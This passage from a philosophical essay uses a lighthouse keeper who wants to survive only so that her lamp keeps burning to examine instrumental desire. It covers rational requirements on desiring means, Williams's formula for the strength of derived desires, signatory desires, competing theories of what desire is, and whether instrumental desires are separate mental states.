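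Gregory requires you to desire a means M only if you attend to the fact that M is a means to something you desire. Few people ever consider the chainsaw, and those who do may feel a very slight pull towards it. Gregory rejects the alternative of requiring a desire for the means only when that desire might affect what the person intends. In cases like Sarah's, the desire cannot affect any intention, yet its absence still seems irrational.

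Gregory's considered version is that if you attend to the connection between M and your end E, rationality forbids the combination of desiring E, believing that M is a means to E, and failing to desire M. Attention has to be a condition for the requirement to apply, rather than part of the forbidden combination, because otherwise a person could become rational just by ceasing to attend to that connection.

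This qualification matters more for survival than for most means, because survival is a condition of nearly everything people do and is easy to overlook. On a calm evening, the keeper may trim the wick and check the oil without thinking of her own death. She believes that the lamp depends on her, in the sense that she would say so if asked, but she has not connected this belief with her wish that the lamp burn. By Gregory's standard, that evening she can lack a desire to survive without being irrational.

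So the five steps need a further premise, that the keeper puts her desire and her belief together. Sinhababu's psychological principle already includes it. This premise will usually be true when her life is in danger, because a gale, or having only a week's food left, would lead her to notice what would happen to the lamp without her.

### Means to a means

Suppose a person wants happiness for its own sake, and wants money because she thinks it would make her happier. She hears of a job that would make her rich and miserable. The job is a means to money, which she wants, so the simple requirement implies that she should want the job. But the job would frustrate the desire for happiness that made her want money.

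Gregory's solution is to apply the requirement only to ends that a person wants for their own sake. Wanting happiness can require her to want money, but wanting money only for the sake of happiness does not require her to want anything further. Bedke handles the parallel problem about reasons similarly, by calculating the weight of a person's reason to take a means directly from what she has underived reason to bring about.

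The lighthouse example has a case like the miserable job. Suppose there is a storm cellar under the tower, cut off from the lamp room. If the keeper shut herself in it with the food until spring, she would almost certainly live, but the lamp would go out on the first night. She wants to survive only for the sake of the lamp, so she is not required to want to go to the cellar, even though it is an excellent means to her survival. She is required to want to eat, at least when she thinks about it, because eating serves her end from two links away by keeping her fit to tend the lamp.

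The restriction makes a derived desire for survival much less open-ended than a love of life. Someone who loves life has some reason to like the cellar, whatever happens to the lamp, but a coherent keeper wants to survive only in ways that would help the lamp.

People don't always check each new desire against their final ones. A cook who wants to make lasagne tonight writes a shopping list without going back to why she wanted lasagne. Gregory thinks this is often sensible, because the full chain of reasoning would take too long, but it leads people into desires that serve only their other instrumental desires. If a gale lasts long enough, a keeper who thinks only "I must stay alive" may likewise begin to want to shelter in the cellar, even if that serves only her instrumental desire to survive.

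### Hunger and how to be rid of it

The best-known objection to a requirement of this kind comes from an example of Broome's. In it, you want to be rid of your hunger and believe that killing yourself would rid you of it. If you must want the means to your ends, it seems you must want to kill yourself, at least a little. Gregory reports that Broome and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood both find this implausible.

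The example in the 2005 paper is about reasons, not desires. Broome is examining Joseph Raz's principle that if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to adopt some plan that would facilitate doing it. In the example, you have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and a tasty and nutritious lunch is on the table. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch or by killing yourself, but you plainly have no reason to kill yourself. Broome adds that even a very slight reason to stay alive would settle the matter, because the fact that death would prevent hunger does not count against that reason "in the least degree". Broome concludes that a reason to do one or other of two things need not be a reason to do each of them.

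Gregory defends the requirement on desire with four replies. First, the requirement applies only to means that a person has considered, and hungry people rarely consider suicide as a remedy. Second, if someone does consider it, the desire they are required to have would be extremely weak, and many stronger desires would oppose it. Gregory says the same about a man who wants a bigger house and notices that he could afford one if he killed his father for his money. The man should desire his father's death, but so faintly that merely mentioning the desire would mislead. Third, the requirement is wide-scope, so the hungry person could satisfy it by dropping the desire to be rid of hunger. Perhaps that desire only sounds reasonable because we confuse it with the desire to be full, which suicide would not satisfy. Fourth, the desire to be rid of hunger is probably not a final desire. If it derives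 from a desire for food, the requirement applies to the desire for food, and suicide is not a means of getting food.

The appeal to attention doesn't solve the problem, because Broome's readers *are* considering the connection and most of them still feel no pull. The appeal to weakness still leaves a small desire, where Broome's verdict about reasons would suggest none. The last reply seems the best because it explains why there should be no pull. The hungry person cares about eating, or not suffering, as part of a life that goes on. But this explanation depends on the details of hunger. If a person's only final desire were for a certain pain to stop, death really would satisfy that desire, and Gregory's requirement would imply that she should want to die once she thought of it.

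The two cases also differ in that suicide is only one of several ways to stop being hungry, whereas the keeper believes that her survival is *necessary* for the lamp. Few people think that rationality requires us to take every possible means to an end. Someone going from London to Paris need not take both the train and the plane. It is much more plausible that rationality requires us to take necessary means, which are the kind that Broome's own requirement on intention covers. If the requirement on desire covered only necessary means, the hunger case would not be a counterexample to it, and the keeper would still have to want to survive.

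However, that restriction would be too severe as an account of wanting, because people reasonably want things that would merely help, as Sinhababu's principle allows. The restriction would also give the wrong result when there is no oil, since the keeper's survival is then necessary but useless. A better way to deal with remote, useless and redundant means is to ask *how much* a person should want them.

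### How strong the derived desire should be

Gregory mentions, without committing to it, the natural view that the strength of an instrumental desire should match the strength of the final desire behind it, weighted by the person's confidence that the means would serve the end. This view leaves out special attitudes to risk, which some philosophers think a rational person may have.

Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, develops a version of the idea that applies to any proposition and not just to actions, so that it covers survival without adjustment. Start with what a person cares about for its own sake, and let it assign a value M(w) to each complete way the world might be, w. The instrumental value of a proposition p is then

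u(p) = Σ c(if p were so, w would be so) × M(w),

where c is the person's degree of confidence and the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. In words, u(p) is the value she should expect if p were true.

Williams argues for the formula by comparing desires with beliefs. A belief is accurate if it matches the truth. An instrumental desire is "apt" if its strength matches the value, judged by the person's own final desires, that would in fact result if its object came about. Nobody knows what would in fact result, but some patterns of desire are further from aptness than they need to be, whatever the facts are. Suppose starvation is the only danger on the rock, so that the lamp would burn if the keeper lived in exactly the cases where it would burn if her food lasted. She values the lamp's burning at 100 and its going out at 0, but she wants to live with a strength of 90 and wants the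 food to last with a strength of only 50. Williams measures distance from aptness by summing the squared errors. If the lamp would burn, her errors are 10 and 50, which gives 2,600. If it would not, they are 90 and 50, which gives 10,600. Wanting each with a strength of 70 would have brought her closer to aptness in both cases, with totals of 1,800 and 9,800.

Williams proves that, when there are finitely many possibilities, any pattern of desires that does not fit the formula for *some* assignment of probabilities is beaten in this way. To conclude that these probabilities must be the person's own degrees of confidence, Williams adds the premise that a rational person's confidence consists in whatever plays the role of the probabilities in her practical reasoning.

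The keeper values only the lamp's burning until spring, which is worth 100, so by the formula the value of any p is 100 times her confidence that the lamp would burn if p were true. Suppose she gives it a 0.9 chance if she lives. In the original example the lamp was certain to go out if she died, but suppose now that a clockwork feed gives it a 0.3 chance without her. Her survival then has a value of 90 and her death a value of 30. She should want to survive only as much as the difference, 60, because she could expect the other 30 even if she died.

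| Situation on the rock | Chance that the lamp burns if she lives | Chance that it burns if she dies | Strength of the derived desire to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing else can tend the lamp | 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| A clockwork feed might keep it going | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 |
| An equally good assistant would take over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A better automatic lamp starts only if she dies | 0.9 | 0.98 | −8 |
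| There is no oil | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, an ordinary situation, a keeper who cares only about the lamp shares the rock with an equally good assistant. She has no derived desire to survive, even though she would be the one to tend the lamp if she lived. In the fourth row, an automatic lamp that is slightly more reliable than the keeper stays locked while anyone on the rock is alive, so the same reasoning gives her a mild desire to die. An impersonal goal therefore gives an agent a derived desire to survive only in circumstances where its death would leave the goal worse off, and the strength of that desire depends on how much worse off.

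Subtracting the value of death means comparing survival with what would otherwise happen. Bedke considers this baseline for actions and rejects it. In Bedke's example, a philosopher who wants to finish a paper has a 0.75 chance of finishing it at home, 0.75 at a coffee shop, 0.5 in the park and 0.25 at the cinema. He will go to the coffee shop, and if he didn't, he would go to the cinema, so the coffee shop adds 0.5 to his chances. Staying at home adds nothing, because if he didn't stay there he would go to the coffee shop. Yet the two places are equally good for finishing the paper. Bedke instead compares every action with a single baseline, the worst action available for the end, which gives home and the coffee shop the same weight.

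This shifting-baseline problem does not arise for survival, because the only alternative is dying. If we used the worst alternative as the baseline anyway, the second row would still give 60. In the fourth row, survival is the worst alternative for the lamp, so it would get 0 and death would get 8. These numbers differ from the table's, but the keeper would still prefer death by the same margin.

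The choice of baseline matters in the hunger case. Suppose the baseline is what would otherwise happen. If you are going to eat the lunch on the table, killing yourself has no value as a remedy, because it would not make you any less likely to be hungry this afternoon. If the baseline is instead the worst you could do about your hunger, which is not to eat, then killing yourself prevents hunger as well as lunch does. Broome's verdict that it does not count in the least fits the first baseline. That is some evidence for using that baseline to measure how much a person should want something, even if Bedke is right that it is a poor guide to choosing among several actions.

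### Counting the lamp twice

Treating the derived desire as a further weight in the keeper's decisions, once it has a number, leads to mistakes. Suppose a storm is about to wreck the clockwork feed. The keeper can start a sturdier mechanism from the outside gallery, which would give the lamp a 0.95 chance of burning until spring, but the sea will sweep her away as soon as she has started it. Or she can stay inside and tend the lamp herself, with the usual 0.9 chance.

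Judged by her one final desire, going out is worth 95 and staying in is worth 90, so she should go out. But suppose she reasons: "I also want to survive, with a strength of 60, and only staying in would satisfy that." She adds 60 to the 90, gets 150, and stays in, even though staying in is worse for the only thing she cares about.

Her mistake is to count the lamp twice. The 60 measured how much her living would improve the lamp's chances, and the 90 already includes that. Bedke guards against a simpler form of the same mistake by ruling that an end is never a means to itself, since its weight would otherwise count once as an end and again as a means.

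The 60 is also out of date, because it was calculated by comparing survival with the death the keeper had reason to expect, which would leave the lamp to an unreliable clockwork. The death she now faces would come after she had started a better mechanism. Surviving is now worth 90 and dying is worth 95, so the strength of her derived desire to survive is −5. If she recalculated it whenever her situation changed, it would always favor the same option as her final desire, and adding it in would gain nothing.

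If she also loved life for its own sake, with a strength of 60, the correct totals would be 150 to 95, and staying in would be the rational choice. Her survival could also serve a second final desire. Suppose she wants a complete weather log for the winter for its own sake, with a strength of 20, and the log has a 0.9 chance of completion if she lives and none if she dies. That adds 18 to the 60 from the lamp and the clockwork feed, so she should want to survive with a strength of 78. Adding the two contributions does not count anything twice, because they come from different ends. Gregory points out that ends do not always combine so simply. A dish that is both tasty and healthy may be more desirable for having both qualities, but two tastes that a person likes separately may be unpleasant together.

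### Surviving as a means and surviving as a sign

An agent could be glad to find herself alive in March without having wanted survival as a means to anything. Imagine another lighthouse, with an automatic lamp and a lodger who plays no part in running it. Her only final desire is that the lamp burn until spring. The lamp and the stove that heats her room draw oil from the same tank, and the stove burns at the same rate whether she is there or not. If the tank holds enough oil, she will probably live and the lamp will probably stay lit, but if it runs dry, she will probably freeze and the lamp will probably go out.

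The lodger's survival would be good news about the lamp. The keeper might put the chance that the lamp burned all winter at 0.9 if the lodger is alive in spring and 0.3 if she is dead. The difference, times 100, is again 60. But the lodger's survival does nothing to keep the lamp burning. If she choked to death in January, the tank would hold just as much oil.

Williams's formula gives the right answer because it compares what *would* happen if she lived with what would happen if she died. The oil would be the same either way, so the two values are equal and the difference is 0. Bedke makes a similar point using the philosopher Niko Kolodny's example of a boxer with an involuntary twitch that always comes just before he throws a punch. A punch is more likely to land given the twitch than without it, but twitching is not a means of landing one. For Bedke, a means has to *make* the end more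 probable, and it is not enough for the end to be more probable given the means.

The lodger has a signatory desire, a term that Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, takes from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. A desire for p is signatory if it derives from a desire for q through a belief that p would be a sign of q but not a cause of it. In Dealy's example, Tom has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him, and he badly wants a reply that reads "Yes". He doesn't think the reply would make her like him.

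Dealy thinks Tom wants more than just to know how Judy feels. If hackers encrypted Tom's messages so that he could never read them, he would still hope there was a "Yes" among them. A dying man who wants Atlantis to have existed may give up hope of finding out and still hope there are Atlantean artefacts on the seabed. Similarly, the lodger can hope to be alive in spring because of what it would indicate about the oil, not because she could then look up and see the lamp.

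Wanting survival as a sign normally gives a person no reason to protect herself. Dealy observes that people seldom try to manufacture signs, because a manufactured sign is no longer evidence. If you doctored your own inbox, you would not learn that your job application was going well. If the stove went out and the lodger kept herself alive with blankets, her survival to March would no longer be evidence that the oil had lasted.

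Dealy's more surprising claim is that a person can have a reason to produce a sign of something he wants, if the sign stays reliable when he produces it himself. Donny believes that a nearly infallible predictor has posted him a million dollars if and only if she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. Bowling a strike cannot affect what is in the post, and he expects no pleasure from it, only a sleepless night. Still, he wants to bowl a strike, and he believes that bowling is a means to bowling one. Dealy argues that this gives him a reason to bowl, in the sense of "reason" that depends on his own beliefs and desires, and that he would be open to criticism if he stayed at home with no reason to do so.

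A lodger in Donny's position would believe that a predictor filled the tank last autumn if and only if the predictor foresaw that the lodger would survive. By Dealy's argument, the lodger would then have a reason to wrap up warm, although she knew that doing so could not add any oil to the tank. Williams's formula still gives her survival no value, because the amount of oil would be the same whether or not she survived. The conflict is smaller than it looks, since Dealy regards such reasons as inferior and holds that reasons grounded in what a person wants for its own sake can override them. Suppose that the lodger could keep from freezing only by taking a little of the lamp's oil. Her desire for a sign that the tank was filled would favour taking it, but her desire for the lamp to burn would override that, and she should leave the oil alone. In the same position, the keeper might be right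 to take the oil, because staying alive to tend the lamp could do more to keep it burning than the little oil she used.

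## What counts as a desire, and what each theory says of the derived state

Whether the keeper's "I survive the winter" is a genuine desire depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. The disagreement hardly matters in everyday cases. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, think it a good idea and keep thinking about it. Most theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey treat one such effect as essential to desire and the others as usually accompanying it.

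But motivation can change without a change in pleasure. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies describes experiments in which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge changed the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brains of rats. Rats with extra dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips, a sign of pleasure, no more often when they ate it. Rats with too little dopamine showed hardly any interest in food, and could starve unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Similarly, we know that the keeper will protect herself, but not whether she is afraid of dying or whether living until spring strikes her as good.

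### A disposition to bring it about

Lauria and Deonna (2017) write in *The Nature of Desire* that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a matter of motivation, though few have defended the assumption in detail. On the simplest version, to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring about p. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. On Michael Smith's more careful version, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. A person can have this disposition while asleep, or while a stronger desire keeps her from acting on it.

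The keeper seems to pass Smith's test easily. She believes that rationing her food, boiling bad water and barring the door will help her to live, and she is disposed to do all three. On Smith's theory, her disposition to do whatever she thinks will keep her alive is a desire to survive, so a sceptic who accepts the theory can't say that she has only the disposition.

The word "whatever" causes a difficulty, since the keeper has no tendency to shut herself in the storm cellar, where she would live and the lamp would go out. Adding "all else being equal" doesn't help, because if the lamp's fate were the same either way, she wouldn't care whether she lived. But a strict reading would exclude almost every instrumental desire. Someone who wants to put a coin in the slot to get a soda has no inclination to put in a bent coin that would jam the machine. A dispositional theorist who wants to keep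 such desires should require only a disposition to take the actions that don't defeat the purpose of wanting p.

Some contrast between a desire and a mere disposition remains. Suppose the keeper flinches whenever her foot comes near the edge of the gallery. The flinch helps keep her alive, but if she learned that the gallery was sound and the floor indoors was rotten, she would go on flinching outside and stepping freely inside. Her disposition to protect herself, unlike the flinch and the stutter, leads her to adopt new means when she learns of them. If she learns that the water is bad, she boils it, and if she learns that boiling will not remove the poison, she melts snow instead.

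Even that may not be enough for a desire. In Warren Quinn's example, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. As Smithies describes him, he presses whatever buttons he believes will turn a radio on, so his disposition is as sensitive to means as the keeper's. But turning on radios seems pointless even to him, and Smithies concludes that he is motivated to do it without wanting to.

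A defender of the dispositional theory can reply that a desire requires more than one disposition. Some versions require a tendency to feel pleasure as well as a tendency to act. The radio man has only the tendency to act, and the keeper may or may not have both. Unlike him, she can explain that she protects herself so that she can tend the lamp. But her desire about the lamp makes her behaviour sensible from her own point of view, and it would do so even if her tendency to protect herself were not a desire.

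A desire might instead differ from a mere disposition in that the agent reasons from it, provided that she can reason from a desire without thinking about it. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) that a desire can be in the background of a decision without being in the foreground. It is in the background if it helps to produce the decision, and in the foreground only if the agent also thinks about the fact that she has it and counts that fact in favour of what she decides. When the keeper finds that the water is bad, she thinks about fuel and kettles, and need not think "I want to survive, and boiling the water would satisfy that want".

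So the absence of any such thought is no evidence that she lacks the desire. But we can't infer that she has it just because desires can be in the background, since her only background desire could be for the lamp to burn. It would be better evidence if she treated survival as something to plan for. Suppose she counts her tins, divides them by the days left until spring, and then looks for other ways to last that long, without working out again at each step what the lamp requires. Her survival would then guide her reasoning, which it could not do in a flinch.

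### What the reward system treats as a reward

Timothy Schroeder's theory, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, starts from what causes the familiar effects of desire. They define having an intrinsic desire regarding P as "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). "Intrinsic" here means final, and a reward is anything that triggers a certain kind of unconscious learning.

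The brain's reward system learns by predicting how much reward the next moment will bring and subtracting that prediction from the reward that arrives. If it predicted 2 and received 5, it produces a learning signal of +3. This signal raises the value it records for whatever exceeded the prediction and makes the behaviour that led there more likely. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, who is new to dancing, times a backward step to match his partner's movement, and his partner smiles. If the smile sets off a positive signal, Juan will be more likely to make that step again, and on their theory he wanted the smile, or something it signified, such as his partner's approval.

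A steady flame may do for the keeper what the smile does for Juan, but it is more doubtful that her own survival does. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*, a mental representation is an intrinsic desire only if it can still produce reward signals when the brain no longer associates it with anything else. Finding herself alive after a fever might well produce a reward signal in the keeper, but only because her brain associates it with the lamp staying lit. She therefore has no intrinsic desire for her survival, as the theory defines it. Arpaly and Schroeder allow that people have instrumental desires, but give no separate theory of them because they think there is nothing interesting about such desires apart from the intrinsic desires they serve.

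Failing this test doesn't count much against the keeper's wish to survive. The reviewer points out that, for Schroeder, even a desire for food is only instrumental, because it serves unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on near certain levels. The reviewer doubts that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. But if Schroeder is right, the keeper's wish to survive is no less a desire than the child's wish for the roll.

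Critics find Schroeder's theory hard to believe because it implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather, as long as representations of sunshine drove its learning in the right way. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind, so we have to discover its nature by investigation. We might find that the effects by which we first recognise desires aren't essential to them, just as gold can lose its familiar colour in an alloy and still be gold.

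Pober accepts that approach but disputes which part of the reward system matters. In one example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and the thought of them disgusts her, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. If wanting something is a matter of how the system responds when it arrives, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs even while they disgusted her. Pober instead identifies desires with the system's predictions that something will be rewarding. This would better suit a wish to survive the winter, since that outcome arrives only once, in spring, and a keeper who died in January could not learn from it. But Pober's theory, too, covers only final desires.

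A review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that some desires could originate outside the reward system, in judgements about what would be best, although every desire may need the dopamine system to produce action. If there are such desires, the keeper's wish to survive could resemble them, because she arrives at it by reasoning about the lamp and not by finding survival rewarding.

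### A reason to survive

On evaluative theories, to desire something is to see it in a favourable light. On older versions, to desire p is to believe that p is good. More recently, Gregory (2017) argues in *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?* that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. This definition covers only desires to act. A review in *Mind* of Gregory's later book, *Desire as Belief*, gives a more general definition, on which to desire something is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about.

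If this is right, the argument about the keeper becomes an inference from some beliefs to another. She believes that she has a reason to keep the lamp lit, that it will stay lit only if she lives, and that she has some chance of success. She concludes that she has a reason to keep herself alive, and in drawing this conclusion she comes to want to survive. This derived desire is as genuine as her desire for the lamp to burn, because both are only beliefs about what she has reason to do.

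If the belief is false and no ship needs the lamp, perhaps she has no reason to keep it lit, and so no reason to survive for its sake. She would still have a genuine desire to survive, but it would rest on a mistake about what matters.

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie defend a close relative of Gregory's theory, on which a desire is an *appearance* of goodness. Appearances and beliefs can conflict, as when a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Gregory argues that when they conflict, desires follow the beliefs. He once saw a trailer that made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but reviewers and friends had told him the film was terrible, and he did not much want to see it. He adds that deliberation, like testimony, often changes what we want but does not normally change how things appear to us.

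This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the appearance theory with the argument about survival, because the keeper reaches her conclusion by deliberation. Living until spring might never *look* good to her, just as the oil in the tank doesn't. A defender of the theory could say that reasoning about the lamp changes how survival looks to her. In reply to a similar suggestion, Gregory says that if appearances respond to information in this way, it is no longer clear how they differ from beliefs.

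The belief theory also faces a difficulty, because people often seem to believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. In an example from the review in *Mind*, someone asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but that he has most reason to help, so he goes. Gregory replies to such cases with the example of Tabatha, who has awful teeth but insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist. When she phones the surgery, she says, quite naturally, that she wants to see the dentist today. Gregory concludes that her earlier remark was only about the pain.

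The reviewer doubts that this handles Kunal's case, and suggests that people use "want" in two senses. *Desire and What it's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2020) draws a similar distinction. In the broad sense, a desire is any state that motivates us, perhaps including a belief about what is good. In the narrow sense, only some of these states are desires, and philosophers disagree about which. Kunal could want to help in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

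Suppose the keeper says, "I don't want to live, I need to." Gregory's treatment of Tabatha does not quite fit, because the keeper dislikes nothing about living. But she may mean only that she does not want to live for its own sake, which is true and consistent with wanting to live for the sake of the lamp. So her remark does not refute the theory, and it leaves open whether she wants to survive in the narrow sense.

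Shaw attacks the theory from the other side, with a desire that seems to involve no belief about a reason. Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of cake for its coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and give him no pleasure. Tom believes her and no longer sees anything in favour of eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. Gregory says that an addict in a similar case may have a primitive drive rather than a desire, but Shaw regards this reply as special pleading if applied to Tom. Even if Shaw is right, the example matters more for the love of life than for the keeper. A person could crave survival while believing she had no reason to go on, but the keeper's wish to survive comes from seeing such a reason.

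### Fear, relief and attention

Smithies thinks the man with the radios lacks any pleasure in the thought of turning them on. On his theory, to desire p is to be disposed to find the prospect of p pleasant when you imagine it, or the prospect of not-p unpleasant. The theory allows desires without motivation. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a race of Weather Watchers, rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour, who care deeply whether it will be sunny. Smithies thinks that taking pleasure in imagining sunshine is enough for them to desire it.

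Strawson had suggested a similar theory, based on how you would feel if you *believed* that p. Smithies prefers imagination because a desire may not last until we believe it is satisfied. In his example, Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she will ever get the chance. The keeper's wish to survive could be like this. When spring comes and the lamp has burned all winter, she may feel nothing about having survived, because her survival no longer makes a difference to anything she cares about. In January, though, she could still imagine surviving with pleasure.

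Fred Feldman objects that a theory of this kind leaves out desires for unpleasant means. In his example, Bob's car has broken down and he has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Feldman says Bob wants to take the walk but gets no pleasure from it or from the idea of it. Smithies replies that Bob may still take pleasure in the walk *as a means*. He may be annoyed if a parade blocks his route, and pleased if he finds a way round it. If he has no such feelings, even when he imagines these events, it is reasonable to deny that he wants to walk. His desire for beer and his belief that he must walk to get it are enough to explain why he sets off.

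On Smithies's theory, then, whether the keeper wants to survive depends partly on her feelings. Imagine two keepers who both want the lamp to burn and take equal care to stay alive. One is frightened when the gallery rail gives way and overjoyed to find a forgotten case of tinned meat. The other logs both events and adjusts her plans, but feels nothing about them or about the thought of dying. Smithies's theory implies that only the first keeper wants to survive. It is therefore incompatible with step 3 of the original argument, since the second keeper also wants the end and sees what it depends on. Someone who accepts Gregory's requirement on desire would have to call her irrational if she lacks the desire, but Smithies can say that she does everything her end requires.

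Even the first keeper's feelings may not prove that she has the desire. In *Decision-Making and Goals*, Carruthers (2025) argues that the ordinary notion of desire conflates two very different kinds of mental state, affective desires and goals. *Pleasure and Desire* describes an affective desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Goals and intentions result from decisions and have no feeling of their own. But according to *The Will*, signs of progress towards a goal tend to feel good and obstacles tend to feel bad.

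The first keeper could therefore be frightened by the broken rail even if survival were only a goal of hers. It would be more than a goal if a pleasant feeling at the thought of surviving helped her decide to protect herself, rather than arising only after she had decided. If Carruthers is right that we use one word for two kinds of state, the question "does she want to survive?" may have two answers.

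T. M. Scanlon's account gives attention the role that pleasure has in Smithies's. A person desires p if the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. If the keeper attends only to the ice on the steps and the noise of the rail during a gale, she is attending to dangers, not to what counts in favour of living. To fit the account strictly, her mind must also keep returning to a thought like "the lamp needs me".

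Gregory objects that how often something comes to mind is a poor guide to how much we want it. He wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches far more often. A defender could reply that Scanlon was describing desires that are active at the moment and did not offer a complete theory. A fuller version could count a person as desiring p if she is *disposed* to have her attention drawn to reasons for p. The keeper could then want to survive even on calm evenings when she never thinks about survival.

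Some philosophers count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features, rather than choosing a single one. By that standard, the frightened keeper almost certainly wants to survive, and the keeper with the log is a borderline case.

| What desiring p is | Does the keeper desire "I survive"? |
|---|---|
| Being disposed to do what one believes will bring about p | Yes, unless the theory also requires a disposition to feel pleasure |
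| Having a reward system that treats p as a reward | No, since the definition covers only final desires |
| Believing that one has a reason to bring about p | Yes, once she draws the inference |
| Its appearing to one that p is good | Doubtful, since she gets there by reasoning |
| Being disposed to feel pleasure in imagining p, or displeasure in imagining not-p | Only if she has such feelings, at least about survival as a means |
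| Having one's attention drawn to what counts in favour of p | Sometimes, or always if a disposition is enough |

### What a theory of desire is for

These theories may not all be answering the same question. Suppose someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. In ordinary talk, she wants to eat it, and denying this would be pedantic. If we are trying to explain her behaviour, it matters much less whether we say so. She wants a sweet taste and believes that the apple will provide one, which explains why she picks it up and why she will put it down after one bite. If we are doing ethics, and count desires because fulfilling them is supposed to be good for people, we should say that she doesn't want to eat it, because chewing on plastic wouldn't do her any good.

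Whether the keeper wanted to survive depends on why we are asking, much as it does with the temptation to eat the plastic apple, although her wish doesn't rest on a mistake. A relief crew who found her half-starved beside her rationed tins would say that she had wanted to live, and in ordinary English they would be right. A psychologist could describe the same winter by mentioning only her concern for the lamp and her beliefs about what it depended on. And if a rescuer could save either the keeper or the lamp, and cared only about giving her what she wanted, he ought to save the lamp.

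## Whether an instrumental desire is anything beyond the desire and belief behind it

A psychologist who explains how the keeper acted that winter without mentioning a wish to survive may have left out a further state of mind that the keeper's reasoning produced. Or the explanation may be complete, because the wish may consist only of the keeper's concern for the lamp, her beliefs about it, and the way they fit together.

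On the separate-state view, an instrumental desire is a mental state in its own right, normally caused by the desire and belief behind it. On the reductive view, it is just that desire and belief, suitably related. People on both sides can agree that the keeper wants to survive for the sake of the lamp. Either view can also explain her disposition to protect herself, so that disposition doesn't settle which view is right.

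### Forms of the reductive view

Michael Smith defends the reductive view in the first part of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt 2004). He writes that an instrumental desire is "just the complex state of having" non-instrumental desires and means-end beliefs that are suitably related. Cox reports that many philosophers of mind accept this view.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a similar claim in *In Praise of Desire*. They write that instrumental desires "do not appear to have interesting lives of their own" and are mere manifestations of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs. Their claim is less definite than Smith's. A rash is a manifestation of measles, but it is also an effect of measles and so distinct from it. Someone could therefore agree that instrumental desires are manifestations and still count them as separate states.

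Sinhababu agrees with Smith that there is nothing beyond the combination of desire and belief. Smith counts that combination as an instrumental desire, but Sinhababu writes in *Humean Nature* that such combinations "shouldn't be counted as desires". On his view, combining a desire with a belief does not give the agent a second desire.

The blog post *Theorizing about desire* (2008) proposes that we ignore instrumental desires for normative purposes only. That could be sensible even if every instrumental desire were a separate state from the desire and belief behind it.

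Step 4 of the argument about the keeper is that she desires "I survive the winter". This is true on Smith's version, but it adds nothing to her goal and her belief except that she has put them together. On Sinhababu's version, it is strictly false, because she has one desire, for the lamp to burn, and a belief that directs it towards staying alive.

This denial is hard to reconcile with Sinhababu's principle that reasoning *creates* a desire for the means. If the combination of desire and belief isn't a desire, it is unclear what reasoning has created. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, reads the principle literally and concludes that, for Sinhababu, a desire and a belief combine to produce a new desire. Perhaps Sinhababu means only that reasoning produces a combination that people ordinarily call a desire. But then the principle describes how two states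 combine, and the keeper's reasoning has not given her a second desire.

### Putting the desire and the belief together

Smith needs the words "in a suitable relation" because a person can have both the desire and the belief without having the instrumental desire. In Gregory's example, you want to sell more widgets, and you learn something that, together with what you already know, implies that a different website layout would increase sales. You might immediately want to change the layout, but if the inference is long or you are tired, you might not. The keeper is in this position on a calm evening when she isn't thinking about what would happen to the lamp without her.

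So both sides have to explain what changes when a gale gets up and the keeper makes the connection. On King's "puzzle piece" model, two mental states join and stay joined, but each remains what it was. On the "offspring" model, they produce a third state, as when someone who believes two premises comes to believe the conclusion. King also describes a "cake" model, in which the original states disappear into the new one. That model can't fit the keeper, since she still wants the lamp to burn.

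The reductive view depends on the puzzle piece model, and the separate-state view depends on the offspring model. King doubts that a desire and a belief merely fitting together counts as reasoning, because reasoning should have a conclusion. If King is right, anyone who thinks the keeper *reasons* her way to a wish to survive has some grounds for thinking the wish is a state separate from the desire and belief behind it.

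Smith would not accept this, because he thinks that instrumental rationality has no special connection with reasoning. He takes it to be coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and her means-end beliefs. This view also answers the worry that step 3 is empty, since it seems pointless to require a rational agent to form a further desire if there is none to form. Smith can say that an incoherent keeper is at fault because her goal and her belief do not cohere, not because she lacks a further desire. He adds that only some of a person's means-end beliefs are about actions open to her, so the requirement need not always affect what she chooses, which fits the keeper's case because her survival is mostly not an action.

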